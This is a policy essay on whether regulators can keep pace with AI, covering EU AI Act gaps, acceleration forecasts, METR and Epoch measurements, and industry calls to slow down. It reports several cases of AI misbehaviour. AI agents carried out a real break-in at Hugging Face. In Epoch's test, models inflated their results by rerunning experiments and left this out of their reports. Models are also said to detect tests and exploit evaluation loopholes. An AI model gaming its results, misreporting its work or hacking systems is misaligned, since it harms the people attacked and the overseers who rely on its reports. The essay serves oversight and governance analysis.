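Some governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT was released. The Council adopted its position six days after the release, and the text already mentioned general-purpose AI, though it left the details for later. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for developers of large models to its version. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, but the final text includes binding duties in a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers have to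 document their models and summarise the training data. If a model carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a very large scale, they also have to test it for dangers, secure it and report serious incidents.

Legislators agreed on rules for such models about a year after ChatGPT's release. That was quick for the EU, and it was possible because they could add the rules to an unfinished bill. The duties did not begin until 32 months after the release, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year after that. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

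### The training-compute threshold

The negotiators also had to decide which models carry systemic risk. Under the Act, the Commission presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic calculations. Developers can work out this total before training starts, when there is no model to test. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which gives the authorities early notice.

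Engineers often estimate the figure with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of them for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained the model to reason at length and released the result as R1. This extra training took comparatively little computing, so R1 was still well below the threshold. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest, compared with 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models in the world at mathematics.

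R1 owes part of its ability to the long chain of reasoning it writes before each answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts contributed to, call this inference-time scaling. They report that it brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so for a model of this size:

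500-token answer: 2 × 37 billion × 500 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹³ operations

the same answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning: 2 × 37 billion × 10,500 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁴ operations

The second answer takes 21 times as much computing, but the training total doesn't change. A developer can't get under the threshold by moving work from the first stage of training to a later one, because the Act counts all the computing used to improve the model before release. It does not count the computing that customers pay for afterwards.

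The legislators foresaw some of this and let the Commission declare that a smaller model carries systemic risk, based on its test results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. The largest developers' best models probably exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations anyway. The weakness therefore matters most for mid-sized models, where the Commission has to notice that one has become dangerous.

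The developers also supply the figures themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three organisations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build its ability to check claims about computing and test results.

### Reporting incidents with unreleased models

Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins only once a company places the model on the market. OpenAI never did so with the research model that did most of the hacking in July 2026.

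The gap comes from three definitions, according to 虎嗅's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market as making the model available in the EU for the first time. An AI agent with internet access can hurt people outside the lab before anyone has tried to sell it, so this approach suits AI agents less well than it suits lifts, whose prototypes can't hurt anyone outside the factory.

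Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the July incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think OpenAI had to report it but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if the research model had acted alone, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part.

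OpenAI did tell the AI Office, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to Yicai.

A clearer duty would have done little to stop the break-in, because OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after it had ended. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models would have allowed OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A duty to report near misses would have been more useful, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. But the AI Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August, so it could not have forced OpenAI to do anything in May or June.

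Once it had those powers, the office started quickly and then slowed down. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received one. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In late November, 18 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still asking both companies for details, including how many incidents there had been.

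Staff numbers are part of the explanation. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each company that received a request, if the staff did no other work.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives several causes of the pacing problem, the tendency of law and oversight to lag behind technology. Developers know more about their products than officials do, and they pay better, so they attract the people a regulator would like to hire. Companies lobby to keep arrangements that benefit them. Governments also have to foresee a technology's effects to have rules in place before harm happens. The AI Office had trouble with information and staffing in the July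 case, and the drafters of the 2021 proposal had trouble foreseeing the technology's effects. Clarke and Whittlestone expect these problems to get worse if AI speeds up science, because governments would then have more new technologies to deal with at once.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In April 2021, few businesses depended on large language models, so strict rules would have caused little disruption, but the Commission didn't know which rules to write. It knows far more now, but any strict new rule would disrupt companies across Europe.

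Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their survey doesn't recommend either course.

It reports that more models can now tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release. This makes waiting less attractive. Collingridge could assume that a technology's effects become clearer with time, but if models behave differently in tests, regulators may have to wait for an accident to get good evidence.

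Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. For the response-time test, following his advice means lengthening the time to irreversible harm instead of trying to make parliaments faster.

### What a slow procedure is good for

People want more from a law than speed. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and have a model taken off the market. Officials with that much power need the consent of the people they govern, and there should be limits on what they can do to a company they dislike. Before the 2026 amendment passed, national parliaments received the draft, and the European Central Bank and two advisory committees gave opinions. Some of this is ceremony, but it gives people who would have to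 live with a bad rule a chance to object.

A slow procedure also makes rules more predictable. A company that spends four years developing a medical device wants to know that the requirements will be the same at the end. The EU has weakened this argument, because companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned only weeks beforehand that they could have waited.

Much of the Act doesn't need updating for new models. The ban on social scoring, for example, applies whether a spreadsheet formula or the latest language model does the scoring. The technical parts do go out of date, but the EU can change some of them without repeating the full legislative procedure.

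One way is a code of practice. Experts and companies took just over nine months to write the one for general-purpose models, finishing in July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Act itself had taken 39 months. The 2026 amendment removed a step in which the Commission could formally approve such codes, which should save time in future. But codes have limited legal effect. A company that follows one isn't legally presumed to comply with the Act, as it would be if it followed an official standard. The Commission hasn't yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

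The other way is a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under a power the legislators gave it in advance. The Commission can change the training threshold this way, among other things. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If both say sooner that they won't object, the rule can take effect at once. Even with the extension, this is faster than the 250 days the postponement took, provided the Commission drafts the rule promptly.

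Delegated acts can't close the gap in incident reporting, though, because the Commission can't use them to change the definition of a general-purpose model or the reporting duty. Either the EU would have to amend the Act again, or developers would have to voluntarily report incidents with unreleased models.

### Governments that acted within weeks

On 20 March 2023, a software bug exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI added privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

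The authority already had the power to act under the EU's privacy rules, which had applied since 2018. Its president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, and his colleagues confirmed it afterwards. A mistake would have been easy to reverse, since OpenAI could switch the service back on as easily as it had switched it off. Like the American regulators after the flash crash, the authority acted before it fully understood the problem. Explaining what had gone wrong took much longer, and the authority finished its investigation in December 2024.

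Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 was an entirely new law, but Parliament passed it in six days, between 19 and 25 March. Officials already had a draft from their planning for an influenza pandemic. Hospitals in Italy were visibly overwhelmed, so the government hardly had to argue that the danger was real, and the opposition supported the bill. Most of the new powers would expire after two years, which made them easier to accept.

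Parliament took six days to decide, but the full response took 12 weeks, counting from 31 December 2019, when China reported the first cases to the World Health Organization. The haste also led to errors. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges that police had brought under the Act and found that all of them were wrong.

The EU's fastest recent change to its AI rules followed a scandal too. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in the second week of January. The EU's legislators cited an "urgent need" for a ban on such tools and added one to the amendment already going through the Parliament. They reached a deal on 7 May but set the ban to start on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal, to give companies time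 to adapt. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists it as the ninth forbidden practice.

All these governments were responding to harm that anyone could see, and the quickest could use powers or drafts they already had. But outsiders may not learn that an AI system has misbehaved inside a company's test environment until the company tells them. The AI Office can now have a released model restricted or withdrawn, a power similar to the Italian authority's. But that power applies only to models on the market, so the office probably could not have used it to stop OpenAI's tests in July.

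## The forecast of a century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while the people who have to deal with the consequences go on thinking and holding meetings at much the same pace as now. The EU took 39 months to turn the Commission's proposal into the AI Act. If technology had advanced ten times as fast as usual during that time, legislators would have had to take in more than 32 years of ordinary change before they finished.

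### How research effort could multiply

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution working remotely, grows far faster. They estimate that developers can run a model of a given ability about ten times as cheaply each year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If AI companies spent both gains on running more copies, the AI workforce would grow each year by a factor of

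10 × 2.5 = 25

Growth at that rate is easy to overlook at first. The table below starts from a hypothetical year in which AI contributes 1 per cent as much to research as people do. Human effort grows by 4 per cent a year.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 |

In the first year the total rises by little more than a quarter. A government that took this rise as its warning would then have just over five months before AI was doing as much research as people. But the table assumes that a copy of a model can replace a researcher. A million copies of a model that can't design a useful experiment would add very little, so the growth rate matters less than what AI can do in research.

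MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect 25-fold growth to last. They estimate that training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply. They guess that AI research effort will grow at least 12-fold a year on average over the decade, or about 40-fold a year if AI systems start to speed up improvements to their own software.

Such a feedback loop could also fizzle out. The photocopier saved researchers some trips to the library, including the engineers who were designing the next photocopier, but it didn't set off an explosion in photocopier technology. Suppose one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, which then manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, followed by 1.25-fold, 1.125-fold and so on. The total gain never reaches fivefold, however many generations follow:

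2 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × … ≈ 4.8

For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that this usually happens, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at about 50%.

AI researchers gave similar odds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey. They considered the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The typical respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent. But respondents gave only a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of machines surpassing human workers at everything. Their answers had hardly changed since 2016, so the abilities of recent models probably had little influence on them.

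Progress doesn't grow in proportion to research effort, because discoveries get harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip by then took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hiring those additional researchers took decades, but if AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would increase by the same factor in under a year.

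Slow experiments are a more serious obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. By the bottleneck formula, technology as a whole can't advance ten times as fast if more than a tenth of the original work stays at its old speed.

### The last century, ten times as fast

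MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the developments of 1925 to 2025 had all happened in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have landed on the moon in mid-1929, and the world would have had more than one nuclear close call a year.

| Event | Actual length | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 6 years | 7 months |
| Start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima | 3 years | About 3 months |
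| Cuban Missile Crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |

President Kennedy had more than six days between learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a naval blockade. If events had moved ten times as fast, he would have had about 15 hours. He and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike at first, and his brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different and much riskier choice.

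The danger comes from whatever fails to speed up, because if everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, events would take the same course, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest picturing technology changing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, advisers to the FDA, the American drug regulator, met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the delay was partly because the FDA has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings, but the notice period explains only about half of the wait. The FDA still authorised the vaccine within a year of the first reported cases, which shows that a regulator can hurry when the emergency is obvious.

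Uneven speeds also make the 31-hour missile crisis less realistic. Soviet ships took weeks to carry the missiles to Cuba, and the two leaders needed time to consider each other's letters. If people and ships don't speed up, a crisis between two governments will still take days. But there would be more crises, because the inventions behind them would arrive ten times as often. Governments would then have to make ten times as many decisions, with about the same time for each. They could hire more officials, but the most serious crises would all still go to the same few people, such as the president. A crisis is likely to take hours instead of days mainly if both sides let machines make the decisions.

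### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

AI research is a good place to look for the predicted acceleration, because most experiments run on computers and AI companies are quick to use their own products. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that AI systems could already automate a major part of AI research, and that they increasingly wrote the tests and checked the code (*Automating AI Research*, 2026).

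METR tried to measure the effect from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

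Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the important caveat that METR doesn't know how far the gain extends to open-ended work.

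The public evidence for the estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The result depends heavily on the method, and alternative analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look steeper.

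METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, with hiring and other changes making up the rest. If the total is twofold, the other causes alone would have brought the pace to

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old rate

so AI's contribution, though large, is well short of tenfold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls on the company's chat system, estimated on average that its best internal model let them do their own work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, it is consistent with a twofold overall gain, because an experiment that takes minutes to set up may still have to wait days for a training run. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each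 idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Some of the extra experiments, though, will be ones that people had good reason to skip.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though some researchers had seen early signs of such contributions.

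### What the public could learn, and when

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could speed up its competitors. This concern is reasonable, because publishing a faster way to improve AI could make the problem worse. But the removals mean that governments have to rely on a summary of evidence they haven't seen.

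The company's public account understated the acceleration. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

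A difference of 0.03 is far too small to matter as a measurement, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

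Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended securities filing, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. By then 118 days had passed since 15 July. At twice the old pace, the company would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time.

METR (2026) had already objected in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do research entirely by itself. It also thought the staff survey in the report was too weak to support the conclusion. Nobody has linked the delay to any harm, and it probably did none if METR is right that the risks were low, but a dispute about wording would be riskier with a more dangerous model.

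Measurement may get slower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. When models get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, evaluators have to build a harder one to detect further progress. If models improve faster, evaluators have to do this more often.

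### Designing experiments

METR measured how fast people and AI work together, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's larger growth rates depend on AI that can replace researchers, including in deciding which experiments to run. Coding tests don't show much about that ability, so Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure it separately in *TasteVal*.

The researchers set eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. In every run, the same separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100, a common AI chip, for up to 40 hours over five days. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and limits, but they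 could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison.

Efficiency is measured by the computing time needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

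The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would mean a 16-fold increase in a year. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the newer trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it is based on eight problems and less than a year of data.

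The final scores, by contrast, have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much better at reaching a good result quickly, but their best results haven't improved any faster than before.

The tests were also more clearly defined than most research, because the model knew exactly how its work would be scored and could check its progress at any time. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that information on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

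Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found that every component already existed in the research literature. None of the human experts invented anything either, and forty hours on a single chip may be too little for an invention. The test also left out choosing a problem worth solving, which is an important part of a researcher's judgement.

### Inventing a method

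Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training technique that would beat an already strong one. The technique had to be of the same general kind as SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, 75 times the TasteVal limit, and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) compared the models with SDPO's human inventors.

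GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Sol's figure would be 35 per cent on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from existing techniques. Owen and Bye (2026), who summarised the test in Epoch AI's newsletter, don't count Fable 5's result as an improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. A human researcher therefore had to check everything, which used up some of the time saved.

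Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. They did better but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Exposure to the idea was not enough, so part of the difficulty must lie in making an idea work.

This was one invention in one area, and few human researchers could match a hand-picked success on demand either. To show whether human researchers are better, the test would need to include a group of them with the same task and budget. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary research, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the two papers' own authors rejected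 both results.

These tests used different models, and newer models would probably do better. But the results fit METR's finding that AI speeds up researchers more than it replaces them. For now, adding copies of an AI speeds up the parts of research that AI does well, while people still have to choose the questions and check the answers. The 25-fold growth rate would apply to research as a whole only once AI could do that work too.

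### Slow organisations as a brake

Even if AI research accelerates sharply, its effects on the rest of society may not speed up as much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

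If they are right, slow institutions delay the technology as well as the response to it. A hospital that takes five years to approve a diagnostic program has that time to notice problems elsewhere before the program affects its own patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on the technology spreading faster than institutions can respond, which is less likely when the same institutions decide whether to use it.

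American power companies were selling electricity in the 1880s, but factories saw large gains in productivity only in the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else where it was. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

Current figures on AI look similar in some ways. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is over 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of the year, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on their operating profit, no more than in its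 previous survey.

Profit is an imperfect measure, because a firm that saves money with AI may have to pass the saving on to its customers if its competitors make the same saving. The figures also don't prove that organisations are the obstacle, since companies may hold back because the models aren't good enough. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models scored 65 per cent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that newer models still didn't meet the employee standard. An employer may be sensible to wait for a better model, and could move quickly once one arrives.

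Spending on AI has grown quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first part of 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Revenue can rise that fast even when most firms don't use AI, if those that do buy much more of it. A national average may therefore miss very rapid change in a few industries.

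### Uses that need few users

Slow adoption gives little protection against harms that need only a few users. A criminal gang doesn't have to wait for the average company to reorganise, and the July break-in at Hugging Face required only one company to run the agents. Slow adoption also hurts defenders in cases like OpenEMR, where attackers exploited newly published flaws within 24 hours, while hospitals can take months to install patches.

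MacAskill and Moorhouse list many challenges that rapid progress could bring, some of which could arise before AI is widely adopted. A small group might use AI to help design a biological weapon, though it would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work. A government that wanted to use AI to entrench its power would need control of its own police and army, but not the consent of private business. But disputes over great new wealth would arise only after AI had spread through much of the economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument that adoption will be slow is therefore more reassuring about economic upheaval than about weapons or coups. They don't rely on slow adoption alone, and call society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected defence against AI risks.

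AI companies are an important exception too, because they can give a new model to their own researchers before anyone else can buy it. The feedback loop that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could therefore begin inside one firm. Kapoor and his co-authors take that possibility seriously but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence.

The laboratories still depend on the rest of the economy for money. Todd points out that more revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce better models. If customers stopped increasing their spending, laboratories would have less to spend on experiments, unless investors made up the difference. Slow adoption could eventually slow AI research, but the revenue figures show no sign of it so far.

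### Speeding up the human side

AI could also help people make decisions faster by summarising evidence, comparing options and drafting rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to have good tools for this before any acceleration starts. They think AI advisers could help a lot, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace. They add that some decisions will come before there is a trustworthy superintelligence to leave them to.

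How much time AI saves depends on which step is slow. Hugging Face's staff were able to use it to cut their analysis of the July break-in from days to hours because they had a lot of evidence and a clear question. AI would have helped less with much of Kennedy's six days. His analysts had identified the missiles the day after a spy plane photographed them. He then spent days arguing with his advisers about whether to bomb, and he needed people he trusted to find fault with the plan. A program could have raised the objections in minutes, but Kennedy would still have had to decide whether he believed them.

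Some human delays come from logistics rather than thinking. During the Cuban missile crisis, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. In June 1963, eight months after the crisis ended, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line. If dangerous inventions arrived ten times as often, governments might face the next crisis before they had fixed what went wrong in the last one.

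## The July 2026 statement on slowing AI development

If institutions can't keep up with AI, another option is to slow development of the most capable systems. People in the field call this pacing. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

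### A request for brakes

The signatories asked the government to back international work on the technical methods and rules needed for a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may want more time, but nobody has the means to slow the whole industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as one for tools to use if a slowdown becomes necessary.

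People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree to develop a way to slow AI development, which probably helped the statement attract so many signatories. Signing was also easy because nobody had to give anything up.

All 1,134 first-day signatories worked at companies building advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, as well as Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

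The companies' own support was less formal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei signed under his title, but the signatories' published comments are personal and don't commit their employers.

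### What followed by early December

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August | Congressman Josh Gottheimer supports the statement |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| 12–13 September | Amodei calls for slower improvement of AI models |
| September | The White House takes steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |
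| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |
| By 2 October | Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety |
| 22 November | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes common limits for AI companies |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines a law, and Anthropic announces a delay to its next large training run |
| 4 December | Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replies to Pachocki |

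OpenAI also paused part of its training after the July break-in, which shows that a company can stop some work on its own after a specific safety failure. The company still released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further than the statement. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would make today's AI a crime. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

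Gottheimer wanted mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026), but the September accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Audits could be useful in a later slowdown, but the accord doesn't require a slowdown.

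### Measuring progress

A limit on AI development needs a numerical measure of how advanced a model is, and laws have mostly used training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a different measure, but it also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without crossing 10²⁶ operations in one run, even without limiting the speed of its research. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments need so much of it, but the total for a single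 run is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the higher threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability fivefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two, falling below the lower threshold after about 17 months.

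Pachocki prefers pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Researchers often express loss as perplexity. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words each time.

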